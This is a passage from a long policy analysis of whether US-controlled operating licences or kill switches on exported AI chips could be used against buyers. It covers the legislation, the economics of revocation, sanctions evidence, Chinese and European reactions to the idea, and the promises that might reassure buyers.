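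Malaysia and Indonesia have less to bargain with. Malaysia packages and tests a substantial share of the world's chips, so it could do some damage by retaliating, but mostly to its own industry. If fear of retaliation is what restrains Washington, the countries most exposed to revocation are friendly or neutral ones that had not expected to need leverage against it.

Chipmakers would resist as well. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its trade association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, even though the bill then asked for much less than a kill switch. Such lobbying would be most effective before operating licences were built into AI chips, and could well keep them out altogether. Once the feature existed, a chipmaker would face the same choice Anthropic did in June, and would probably comply too. Nvidia has become more accommodating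 since the scandal broke. On 30 November it said that it was applying the new remote-access rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. It also announced a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board.

### What officials and lawmakers have ruled out

Official statements offer lawful buyers little protection. The press release for the November rule does not mention disabling chips. The AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to prevent the diversion of advanced chips to countries of concern. BIS came closest to addressing the question in May 2026, when it said operators could keep using their chips, but that assurance concerned one set of rules and lasts only until further notice.

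Lawmakers have been more specific, and over time they have moved away from disablement. In 2025, before he co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, Bill Foster planned a bill that would let the United States track AI chips and disable them if they were run without a proper licence. Zuhair's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* cites Reuters for this plan. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, was worried about the Chinese military using large arrays of smuggled chips to develop weapons.

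Foster's idea would not have affected lawful buyers at the time of purchase, because they would have had a proper licence. Revoking an export licence today stops only future shipments, but if the bill had required a valid licence for as long as the chip ran, BIS could also have stopped chips already in use by revoking it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) dropped automatic disablement but could still have led to it. The bill's reporting duties covered only diversion and tampering, so a new entry on a sanctions list would not have triggered them. However, the bill also told Commerce to study further mechanisms, which could have included a kill switch, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out. If Commerce identified a worthwhile mechanism, it was to "develop requirements" for fitting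 it to chips, according to a passage of the bill that Kellerman quotes.

Later drafting is narrower. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add chip security to the defence bill, starting with a public assessment of ways to verify chips and a report to Congress. Supporters of the act also point to a clause on kill switches, quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. Under the clause, the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip works).

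The clause that CAIS Action Fund quotes would prevent Commerce from using this act to require a kill switch, which is narrower than the group's conclusion that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. That would be a real limit if the clause survives in the final defence bill. But chipmakers could still add operating licences voluntarily, and the clause does not clearly stop BIS from making such licences a condition of export under its existing powers. It also does not specify what should happen to renewals when a buyer comes under sanctions. To protect lawful buyers, Congress would have to forbid revocation on grounds other than diversion, or require the Treasury to exempt renewals from its sanctions.

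## What switching off chips would do to a sanctioned country

Switching off a country's AI chips would do more damage, and sooner, than refusing to sell it new ones. Revocation could be very effective at denying a government computing power as long as the chips are fairly new and nobody has bypassed the lock. It is much less likely to change that government's policies.

### Information and cut-off

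Kellerman applies Farrell and Newman's theory of coercion, from *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), to chips. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, partly because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

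"Weaponized Interdependence" examines two main cases. The first is SWIFT, the messaging service that about 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments. Western governments have used it both to trace money and to shut out Iranian banks. The second is the internet, which the United States used to gather enormous amounts of information. But it had no legal machinery for making American internet companies cut foreigners off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better. For chips, that legal machinery already exists in the Treasury and BIS.

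Location data fit the first effect fairly well, especially if a register links each chip to its owner. Some suppliers already monitor their products in a similar way. Cisco (2023), the American maker of network equipment, said it monitored its software licences for unusual relicensing and downloads, to catch products on their way to Russia. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, whereas a payment message names the payer and the payee.

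The chokepoint effect is a worse fit, because a bank depends on SWIFT every time it sends a payment message, while an installed chip needs nothing more from its maker. The natural chokepoint is the sale of new chips. An operating licence would add a second by requiring the owner to renew permission every few weeks. Washington could control renewals more easily than sales, because stopping renewals depends only on the key holder, whereas stopping sales depends on factories in Taiwan and resellers in many countries.

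Chip owners also have less reason to accept an operating licence than banks have to stay with SWIFT. Banks stay because other banks use it, but a licence gives the chip's owner no benefit. Owners would switch to comparable chips that don't need a licence as soon as they were on sale.

### Revocation compared with other measures

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the concept in terms of gaining a bargaining advantage. A government might instead want only to deny computing power to an enemy, without demanding anything. It achieves that as soon as the chips stop, whereas bargaining works only if the other side gives something up.

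| Measure | Speed | Damage | Reversibility | Replacing what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping new sales | Months to years | The fleet stops growing and falls behind | Sales can resume | Rival chips, smuggling, or renting abroad |
| Withdrawing updates and support | Months to years | More faults and security holes | Support can resume | Local engineers and second-hand parts |
| Revocation | Days to weeks | The whole fleet stops or slows | Chips restart, but lost customers may not return | A new fleet, or a way round the lock |

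If BIS barred the operator in Malaysia or Indonesia from buying chips or parts, and 5% of its 20,000 chips failed each year, it would still have 18,050 working chips after two years. Revocation would leave it with no working chips within one licence term. But without a ban on new sales, the operator could buy another fleet, losing little except money and time.

### What the fleet is worth

If the operator's $800 million fleet loses value in a straight line over five years, then after t years

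value left = $800 million × (1 − t ÷ 5)

That probably overstates the value of older chips, so the last column uses an illustrative loss of 40% of the fleet's remaining value each year.

| Age of chips when switched off | Straight-line loss | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $640 million | $480 million |
| 2 years | $480 million | $288 million |
| 3 years | $320 million | $173 million |
| 4 years | $160 million | $104 million |

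Revoking a four-year-old fleet of chips destroys much less value than revoking a new one. A short revocation would also destroy little value, because the operator would get the chips back with most of their remaining value.

These figures leave out the value of the services that ran on the chips. A customer that pays the operator $1 million for computing power may earn several million from what it builds with that power, and would lose the difference until it found another supplier. Adding the operator's lost rent to the equipment value would mostly count the same loss twice, because the equipment's value comes from the rent it is expected to earn.

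The direct loss to a whole country is small. The fleet costs $160 million a year, about 0.04% of the more than $400 billion that Malaysia's economy produces. Switching off one operator would be a disaster for its owners and lenders but would barely show in the national accounts. The effect would be much larger if the chips ran something the government could not easily do without, such as military intelligence work or a national AI model that other industries relied on.

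Sanctions can also make old chips more important to their owner. Four-year-old chips sell for little on the open market because buyers can get better ones, but an owner under sanctions may not be able to. The old chips could be worth far more to that owner than the table suggests, which weakens the argument that revocation matters only in the first few years. The argument is strongest where the country can still buy or rent newer chips elsewhere.

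### Russia since 2022

Russia shows what happens when suppliers leave but cannot switch off the equipment they have sold. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Cisco, Nokia and Ericsson, which had supplied much of the country's telecoms network, stopped selling there. According to Kolomychenko (2024), in *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry*, Russian companies could use the equipment they already had without restriction, but had to handle most repairs and technical support themselves. Kolomychenko expected the existing network to support the economy normally for at least another decade.

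The damage to Russian telecoms operators was mainly to their growth. They cut investment by 23.7% in 2022 and installed over 60% fewer new base stations. They also found other ways to get equipment. Resellers imported 7,442 batches of Cisco-branded equipment that year, worth $62.7 million. Because manufacturers had put trackers in newer machines, the operators' foreign affiliates used those machines themselves and sent their older, untracked ones to Russia. A chip register would be open to the same swap unless it tracked chips for their whole lives.

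Banks had a similar experience. Prokopenko (2023) reports in *Coping with Technology Sanctions in the Russian Financial Sector* that about 85% of the sector's software came from abroad and that half of all Russian companies lost technical support. The financial sector withstood the first shock, but Prokopenko expected the harm to come later, through worse equipment, weaker security and banks spending money on replacing systems instead of improving them. For example, moving from Oracle's database software to a Russian product could reduce performance by 30–50%.

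Much of the foreign software in Russia is still running. The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software Despite Push for Domestic IT* (2026) cites a study by the technology firm K2Tech, which found that around 70% of Russian companies in key sectors still used foreign systems to back up their data. Ukrainska Pravda's *No equivalent* (2026) reports a survey in which 12% of respondents admitted they were waiting for foreign suppliers to come back. The Russian state has gone further in replacing foreign software. Domestic products made up 76% of the software at federal agencies and state-controlled companies by the end of 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software*.

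Cloud services were different because the supplier could cut them off. An EU sanctions package adopted in December 2023 required companies to stop providing certain business software to Russia by 20 March 2024. Microsoft told Russian customers that after that date they would lose access to the services and "any data stored in them" (Data Center Dynamics, *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies*). A Russian distributor soon described "rolling shutdowns" (quoted in The Moscow Times, *Microsoft blocks Russian corporate clients from cloud services, vendor says*, 2024). This is the nearest precedent for revocation, but it was mild because customers had about three months to move their work elsewhere.

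None of this ended the war, but it suggests that revocation would fill a gap, because the sanctions failed to affect equipment that was already installed. The comparison with AI chips is imperfect in two ways. Telecoms equipment stays useful for much longer than an AI chip, so even without revocation, a ban on new AI chips would probably hurt Russia sooner than the telecoms ban did. Russian companies also had little need to break into their own machines, because the machines kept working. If the machines had stopped, many engineers would have tried to unlock them, with the state's support.

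### Would a government give way?

Researchers have argued for decades about how often sanctions work. The standard study, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found that sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. For sanctions imposed after 1973, the rate fell to 24%. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and counted only about 5% as successes, largely because he thought military force had settled many of the others.

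Part of the dispute is about what counts as success. An essay in Cato Unbound that draws on a later edition of the Hufbauer study notes that some sanctions are mainly a response to public anger, like those Ronald Reagan imposed after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Officials expected little from them, and the study did not count satisfying voters as a success. Revoking chips would be a targeted sanction. CNAS (2019) put the academic consensus on success rates at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but only about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans aimed at a single sector.

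All these figures may be too low, because they mostly leave out threats that worked. A government that would rather give way than suffer sanctions has every reason to do so before they start, and then no sanctions appear in the record. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this on 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where the law required officials to make threats openly:

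| Type of dispute | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference for trade alone just missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance, but the overall result was very unlikely to be due to chance. The result doesn't show that threats would have worked on the governments that held out, because those that gave way early may have cared less about the issue. Critics also object that a quarrel over fishing nets is not like one over an alliance. Drezner replies that higher stakes would lower the success rate of both threats and imposed sanctions, without removing the gap between them.

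Counting threats as well as imposed sanctions changes the record considerably. One dataset lists five cases of Russia sanctioning other countries in the 1990s, with a 40% success rate, while Drezner found 39 threats and sanctions, with a 59% success rate. Later researchers built a much larger dataset that covers both threats and sanctions. Scholars still dispute what makes either work. Bapat and co-authors, who tested the competing explanations, write that some scholars think the main factor is whether the target's costs are high enough.

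For chips, this evidence favours threatening revocation over carrying it out, provided that the threat comes with a demand the other government can meet. For example, a government could be told to end a particular contract with a Chinese military supplier or its operators' licences will lapse. If a blocking order triggered revocation automatically, there would be no threat first, and the chips could be off before anyone had told Malaysia what it was supposed to do.

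Drezner argues that sanctions fail against rivals that expect more conflict because giving way now would weaken them in the next dispute. Countries on good terms with the United States have less to fear from conceding. A threat to revoke chips would therefore probably work best on friendly buyers, which Washington has the least reason to threaten, and worst on a government that had already sided against the United States.

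### Hospitals, banks and foreign tenants

An operating licence is tied to a chip rather than to its user. Suppose an operator rents 100 chips to a hospital group to help read scans, 300 to a bank to detect fraud, and 2,000 to a company in Singapore. If the operator came under sanctions and its licences lapsed, all three customers would lose that computing power, although none of them was a target.

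The harm would depend on what the tenants could fall back on. Patient records and bank payments mostly run on ordinary processors, which would keep working, and doctors could still read the scans themselves, though more slowly. The Singaporean company could rent elsewhere if there was spare capacity. Unlike Microsoft's Russian customers, the tenants would probably still be able to copy their data, because revocation would stop the AI chips but not the disks. The danger would grow as hospitals and banks handed more work to AI and kept fewer people who could do that work without it.

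The sanctions on Russian telecoms provide better evidence of civilian harm. Kolomychenko found that they raised prices for ordinary customers and led operators to cut plans for networks in remote regions, while doing little to the war effort. Russian propagandists then presented the hardship as proof that the West was fighting ordinary Russians. The United States had tried to limit the damage by exempting ordinary telecommunications within weeks of the invasion, but many suppliers stayed away because of other sanctions and the risk to their reputations. The United States made similar exceptions for internet technology in Iran, but Farrell and Newman call the benefits of those exceptions doubtful.

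An exemption for chips could be more precise than either. The key holder could keep renewing 400 of the operator's 20,000 licences, enough for the hospital and the bank. It could not easily confirm that the operator was using those chips for patients and fraud checks, since operators move work between machines all the time. But even if the operator used all 400 for something else, the sanctioned owner would gain little. They are only 2% of the fleet, and if they were H100s they would be well below the 758 that BIS lets a data centre offer to Chinese-headquartered customers without a licence.

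Large foreign tenants are harder to exempt. If officials spared the Singaporean company's 2,000 chips, the sanctioned operator would keep collecting rent and would have a useful cluster if the tenant moved out. A notice period would suit such tenants better than a permanent exception. In either case, officials would need to write the exemption before the sanctions took effect, because a later request for relief would probably come too late.

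### When revocation would add to ordinary sanctions

Revocation would add most to ordinary sanctions during a war, or just before one, against a country that has many recent chips in its own buildings and can't replace them quickly. Ordinary sanctions would leave those chips running during that critical period. Stopping them for even a few weeks could be worthwhile, even if the country conceded nothing in return. The government ordering the shutdown would still have to expect the country to attack the locks, and to have prepared to do so if it saw the war coming.

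Switching off chips would add very little where they sit in an American company's data centre, because a blocking order already cuts the owner off there. It would also add little against China for some years, because the chips already imported there, legally or by smuggling, have no known operating-licence lock, and Chinese-made chips will never have one.

Switching off the chips of a single sanctioned company in a friendly country would punish the owner severely but might not keep computing power from whoever Washington was worried about. If the company's customers included a Chinese military supplier, that supplier could move to another data centre unless sanctions applied there too. Sanctioning the supplier itself, and threatening to stop new chip sales to anyone who served it, would do more to restrict its access to computing power and would not affect the company's other customers.

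Realignment without war is the most doubtful case. Switching off Malaysia's chips would badly hurt a few companies but do little damage to the economy. A new Malaysian government that had just signed a defence pact with China would be unlikely to abandon it over several hundred million dollars' worth of ageing equipment. It might agree to something smaller, such as keeping Chinese military users off the chips, but threatening to cut off future supplies could probably achieve that too.

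## How buyers weigh the risk of revocation

If AI chips could be disabled after sale, buyers would have to put a price on the chance of losing them. A small yearly risk would cost a few per cent of the purchase price, which many would accept if they could get no chips otherwise. But buyers have almost nothing to base an estimate on, and a government could break most of the promises it might make to reassure them.

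### Paying first

The operator in Malaysia or Indonesia pays $800 million before its chips start working, and needs years of use to earn the money back. Everyone wants the deal to succeed at the time of the sale. Afterwards, Nvidia has its money, and an election or a war may change US policy. If the chips need operating licences, whoever holds the keys can still stop them at any point in the five years.

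Economists call this a hold-up problem. In the textbook case, a supplier builds a factory useful to only one customer. Once it is built, the customer can demand lower prices, and the supplier will accept almost any price that leaves it better off than closing down. A supplier that expects this will build a smaller factory, insist on protection in the contract, or not build at all.

By threatening revocation, the US government could press an operator of AI chips to drop a customer or hand over its records, rather than to pay money. At the start of the third year, the chips still have $480 million of their value left, so the operator would do better to accept any demand that cost it less than that. A chipmaker that held the key could also start charging for renewals, unless the contract fixed the price.

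### Putting a number on the risk

A buyer can estimate its expected loss by adding up, for each year, the chance that its chips have survived so far, the chance of revocation in that year, and the value it would then lose, multiplied together:

expected loss = Σ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p × Vₖ, for years k = 1 to 5

Here p is the yearly chance of revocation and Vₖ is the value left at the start of year k. For the operator's fleet, the values are $800, $640, $480, $320 and $160 million. If p is 3%, the first year contributes 0.03 × 800 = $24 million and the second 0.97 × 0.03 × 640 = $18.6 million. The last three years add $13.5, $8.8 and $4.2 million, for a total of about $69 million.

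| Yearly chance | Chance within five years | Expected loss | Share of price | Loss per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $24 million | 3% | $1,200 |
| 3% | 14% | $69 million | 9% | $3,500 |
| 10% | 41% | $210 million | 26% | $10,500 |

At a 3% yearly risk of revocation, the operator should be willing to pay up to about $3,500 more for an identical chip that nobody could switch off. These figures don't discount future losses, and they assume that any revocation comes on the first day of a year. If it came halfway through the year, the expected loss at 3% would be about $58 million.

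Choosing p is the hard part. No government is known to have remotely disabled AI chips that a buyer acquired lawfully, but none has had the means, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the risk is low. The operator can judge whether it faces more risk than its neighbours, for instance because a Chinese investor is buying its shares. But two sensible managers could still choose 1% and 10%, and their estimates of the loss would differ almost ninefold.

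The model overstates losses in one respect because it treats every revocation as permanent. A 90-day stoppage would cost the operator about $40 million in lost use, far less than the remaining value of a new fleet. But the model also leaves out lost profits, penalties owed to customers, and the loss of customers who never return.

It also treats a small chance of losing everything like a steady trickle of small losses. If 3% of the chips broke down for good each year, the average loss would be the same $69 million, but the operator could plan for it and keep some spares. Revocation would stop all 20,000 chips within weeks, and spares of the same kind would stop too. An operator that had borrowed most of the money might go bankrupt. Its lenders would know this, and if they expected to recover nothing after a revocation, they would want roughly three percentage points more interest to cover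 a 3% risk. On a $600 million loan, that is $18 million in the first year. (This is the lenders' share of the same expected loss, so it shouldn't be added to the figure in the table.)

Dependence on revocable chips matters more to a government than to a cloud company. A ministry that runs its tax inspections or military planning on the chips could lose far more than their purchase price if they were disabled.

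The model also includes only revocations that happen. If Washington threatened revocation and the operator gave in, the chips would keep running and the formula would show no loss, even though the concession might have been damaging. Threats of sanctions seem to succeed more often than sanctions that are imposed, so such concessions could be a large part of the true loss.

### China and the H20

The best evidence of how buyers react comes from China in 2025 and concerns Nvidia's H20, a chip with no known lock. The US government had just let Nvidia resume selling it there. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain back doors that let their makers control them remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems.

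Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It identified no particular flaw in the H20. CTV News reported that the Chip Security Act, which had prompted much of the concern, had not moved in Congress since its introduction in May.

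A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater risk to Nvidia was that a formal cybersecurity review might follow. China opened such a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

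#### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, and on 5 August it published a longer reply in English, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company said that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. It argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compared the arrangement to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

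Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The chip was designed to encrypt people's communications while letting the government decode them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access deterred users. The precedent supports Nvidia's claim that buyers dislike built-in government access. But people who distrusted Clipper could use other encryption, whereas a company that needs thousands of advanced AI chips has few other suppliers.

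Nothing public contradicts Nvidia's denial, but a buyer cannot fully check it. A buyer could test for an expiring operating licence by running some chips offline for several months, since a chip that needed renewals would eventually stop. This test could not rule out a hidden shutdown command, because the chip would behave normally until the command arrived. A buyer also cannot inspect all 80 billion transistors in an H100. Keeping the chips offline would block most such commands, but a cloud company could not then rent them out.

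In its reply, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional software that customers control. Less than sixteen months later, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which it had introduced as optional. The program cannot disable a chip, so Nvidia has kept its word about kill switches. But a buyer that in 2025 expected the software to stay optional would have been wrong by the end of 2026.

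#### Distrust or industrial policy?

Chinese officials were discouraging purchases more than a week before the summons gave Nvidia a chance to answer. According to Notebookcheck, remarks by the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 15 July angered senior officials, and within a week the internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, a planning agency that has long promoted Chinese chips, then asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether.

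A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) on 12 August said that the guidance fell short of an outright ban and was strongest against using H20s for government or national security work. One would expect this if officials really feared a back door. But the planning agency's request covered every Nvidia chip, including those the regulator had made no accusations about, and Beijing was promoting Huawei's chips at the same time, as TechRadar (2025) noted. Industrial policy and anger at Lutnick explain those steps better than a suspected flaw in the H20 does.

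By late 2026 the dispute had shifted to the more powerful H200. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but Beijing was restricting imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress of Nvidia told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

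Chinese technology companies kept trying to buy Nvidia chips despite official warnings that someone might switch the chips off. They evidently thought the risk was worth taking, perhaps because they badly needed computing power. Their government was much less willing to depend on the United States.

Distrust and industrial policy are hard to separate completely, because one reason to build a domestic chip industry is the fear that a foreign government will cut off supply. On the public evidence, I think the back-door accusation against the H20 was mainly a useful argument for a policy that China already favoured, though I would be wrong if Beijing had secret evidence against the chip.

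CSIS, the Washington think tank, calls the H20 dispute an early example of how embedded security features can provoke a backlash. But no one has shown that the H20 had such a feature, so the backlash was against a proposal. That arguably makes the case more worrying for chipmakers, because a bill that had not advanced was enough to support an official accusation. If Nvidia ever did add such a feature, it could no longer flatly deny the accusation.

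### How verification could win buyers more chips

Some buyers might welcome controls, because the alternative could be no chips at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this argument in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. Without location verification, it says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more sales to buyers it was unsure about.

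This argument has mattered more to the operator since the November 2026 rule, which requires it to get an export licence for new chips. Suppose the chips would earn $1 billion over five years after running costs, $200 million more than they cost, and that BIS would approve 50% of applications for ordinary chips but 90% for chips with an operating licence. Applying for ordinary chips would then be worth 0.5 × $200 million = $100 million on average.

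Lockable chips would have a better chance of approval but also carry a risk of revocation. Revocation would cost the operator a quarter more than the table shows, because the operator would lose profit as well as the value of its chips. At a yearly revocation risk of 1%, applying for lockable chips would be worth 0.9 × ($200 million − $29.6 million), or about $153 million. At 3%, it would be worth about $102 million, barely more than applying for ordinary chips. At 10%, the expected loss would exceed the entire profit, so buying lockable chips would not be worthwhile.

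A location check with no lock would be even better for the operator. If it raised the chance of approval to the same 90%, it would be worth $180 million. CAIS Action Fund's argument is about this kind of verification, and it doesn't justify a switch unless BIS would refuse to approve the chips without one.

It is uncertain whether verification would win approval. The version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga proposed in June 2026 would require Commerce to report to Congress on possible changes that would allow "more flexibility" over where chips with security mechanisms may go, but not to make those changes. It would also let Commerce demand different mechanisms from different regions and companies, so an operator in Malaysia might face stricter checks than one in Japan and still have no better claim to an export licence. CSIS suggests a more direct bargain, in which companies that volunteer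 for verification get American technology under simpler conditions.

The extra access would also have to last. If BIS approved the first 20,000 chips because of verification and then refused the next order, the operator would still have the controls on its existing chips but no continuing access to new ones.

### Promises not to revoke

The US government could try to lower the risk by promising not to disable lawfully sold chips. To rely on such a promise, a buyer would need to know whether it could detect a violation and whether a later government could undo the promise. The chips would be in use for five years, which would include at least one presidential election and two congressional elections.

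#### A ban in law

The most obvious promise to buyers is a law against disabling chips they acquired lawfully. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches is not such a law, although FDD Action, a group lobbying for the bill, said in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the March 2026 version ensured that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips work.

The June wording gives buyers less protection than that. The same section says that Commerce "may" later require improved security mechanisms, and a clause about the Secretary's duties arguably does not limit that discretion. A court might well read the clause more favorably to buyers. But the next few lines also preserve any enforcement power under "any other provision of law", which includes sanctions.

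To be effective, a ban on revocation would have to bind the Treasury as well as Commerce. Congress has limited the President's emergency powers before, by writing exceptions into IEEPA for personal communications and informational materials. Courts relied on those exceptions in 2020 when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. But in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. A statutory ban on revocation would therefore protect buyers fairly well against a President acting alone, but less well against one who had Congress's support. Buyers could at least read the law and would see any attempt to repeal it.

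#### Narrow triggers

Congress or BIS could instead allow revocation only for certain reasons, such as smuggling or a proven violation of the terms of sale. Washington might prefer this because it would keep the power to disable diverted chips. But a later government can change what counts as a violation without changing the promise.

The November 2026 rule is a recent example. It added a licence requirement for existing services and included claims about earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. If an operator had accepted chips that could be disabled "only for violations of export law", the rule could have exposed it to having them disabled even though it was serving the same customers as before.

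Oil and mining companies face a similar problem when they invest abroad, and some of their contracts include stabilisation clauses, which protect them from later changes in the host country's law. A chip contract could likewise define violations by the rules in force on the date of sale. The US government would have to agree to be bound by those terms, since a clause between Nvidia and the operator couldn't override a later sanctions order. The operator would also need to know why a renewal had failed, because the chip shows the same error whatever the reason.

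#### Notice

A promise of 90 days' notice would give the operator time to move its customers elsewhere or to negotiate, but a promise made only on paper would be easy to break. BIS's November rule took effect the day it was published, and Commerce gave Anthropic no notice of its June order.

But the chips themselves could enforce a notice period. If the operator always held unused operating licences covering the next 90 days, a refusal to renew would have no effect until they ran out. No later government could take back those licences, as long as the chips accepted no separate shutdown command and the operator installed no update that cancelled them. The operator would also know if the key holder stopped supplying licences, because it could count the licence files on its own disks. A notice period is the only one of these promises that a buyer could enforce without a court or a government.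 The drawback for the US government is that any smuggler who obtained licences under a false name would get the same 90 days.

#### Compensation

A promise to pay for disabled chips would reduce the buyer's loss and make officials more hesitant to use revocation. Fair compensation for the operator would start at $800 million and fall to $160 million by the beginning of the fifth year. But a later government could refuse to pay. And if the Treasury had blocked the operator's property under sanctions, an American company could not pay the operator directly and would probably have to put the money into a frozen account.

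The promise would be more credible if the money were already outside US control, for example in an account at a third-country bank that had to pay the operator if the chips stopped working. The operator could check the balance. But somebody would have to set aside hundreds of millions of dollars for years, and the US government could threaten the bank with sanctions.

Insurance is a cheaper possibility. Insurers already cover foreign investors against governments seizing their property. At a 3% yearly risk, the first year's premium would have to be at least $24 million to cover expected claims. An insurer would have as little evidence for that 3% as the operator does. It would also worry about insuring several companies in Malaysia, because one decision in Washington could stop all their chips at once.

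#### Appeal

CSIS described the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act as ruling out features that could disable a chip "without due process". The June 2026 clause on kill switches does not mention a hearing or an appeal. A sanctioned company can already ask the Treasury to remove it from the sanctions list and can sue in an American court. Either route can take many months, and judges usually defer to the government on national security.

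An appeal would therefore help the buyer only if the chips kept running until it was decided. Congress could require the key holder to keep renewing the licence during the appeal. The buyer would know within one licence term whether the key holder was complying, but if the government claimed an emergency exception, the buyer would have to return to the same courts to challenge it.

A stronger version would give an independent tribunal its own signing key, so it could renew the licences itself while hearing the case. To end the tribunal's power over chips already sold, a later government would have to pressure the tribunal or get the chips' owners to install new firmware. A tribunal based outside the United States would be harder to pressure, but the US government would be less likely to give it a key for that reason.

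## Allied and non-aligned markets and their alternatives

Distrust of American chips changes what a buyer orders only if the buyer can get other chips, and in 2025 and 2026 most buyers could not. European governments publicly worried about depending on American technology, and Brazil and Egypt considered Huawei's chips, but the largest known orders outside China still went to Nvidia and other American designers. Buyers may have more choice by the time chips with operating-licence locks are common.

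### Europe

A dispute over an email account did a lot to alarm European governments. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, AP reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true if only Khan was disconnected, and Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the disconnection. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

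Microsoft had already tried to reassure its European customers. In April 2025 it promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could run the services if Microsoft had to stop. The promise to sue offers limited protection, because a company usually has to obey a binding order while challenging it. The backup is more useful, since it could work without Microsoft's help.

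None of this has visibly changed chip orders. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. But the public supercomputers Europe has bought so far mostly use American designs. Jupiter, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and France chose AMD chips for its next large machine. Mistral, the French AI company often presented as Europe's answer to American developers, ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips for its own cloud service. The court could replace its office software because a usable substitute existed, but no European company makes a comparable substitute for a large AI chip.

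European ownership of the data centre still offers some protection, since a blocking order would not stop the chips inside from working. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, so many customers don't have that protection, and operating licences would take it away from the rest.

European buyers also can't assume that Washington will treat them all as close allies. The chip quotas that the Biden administration published in January 2025 gave the easiest terms to only ten of the European Union's 27 members, excluding Poland among others.

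### The Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accepted American security terms in return for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment as part of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. Humain said it would not buy from Huawei.

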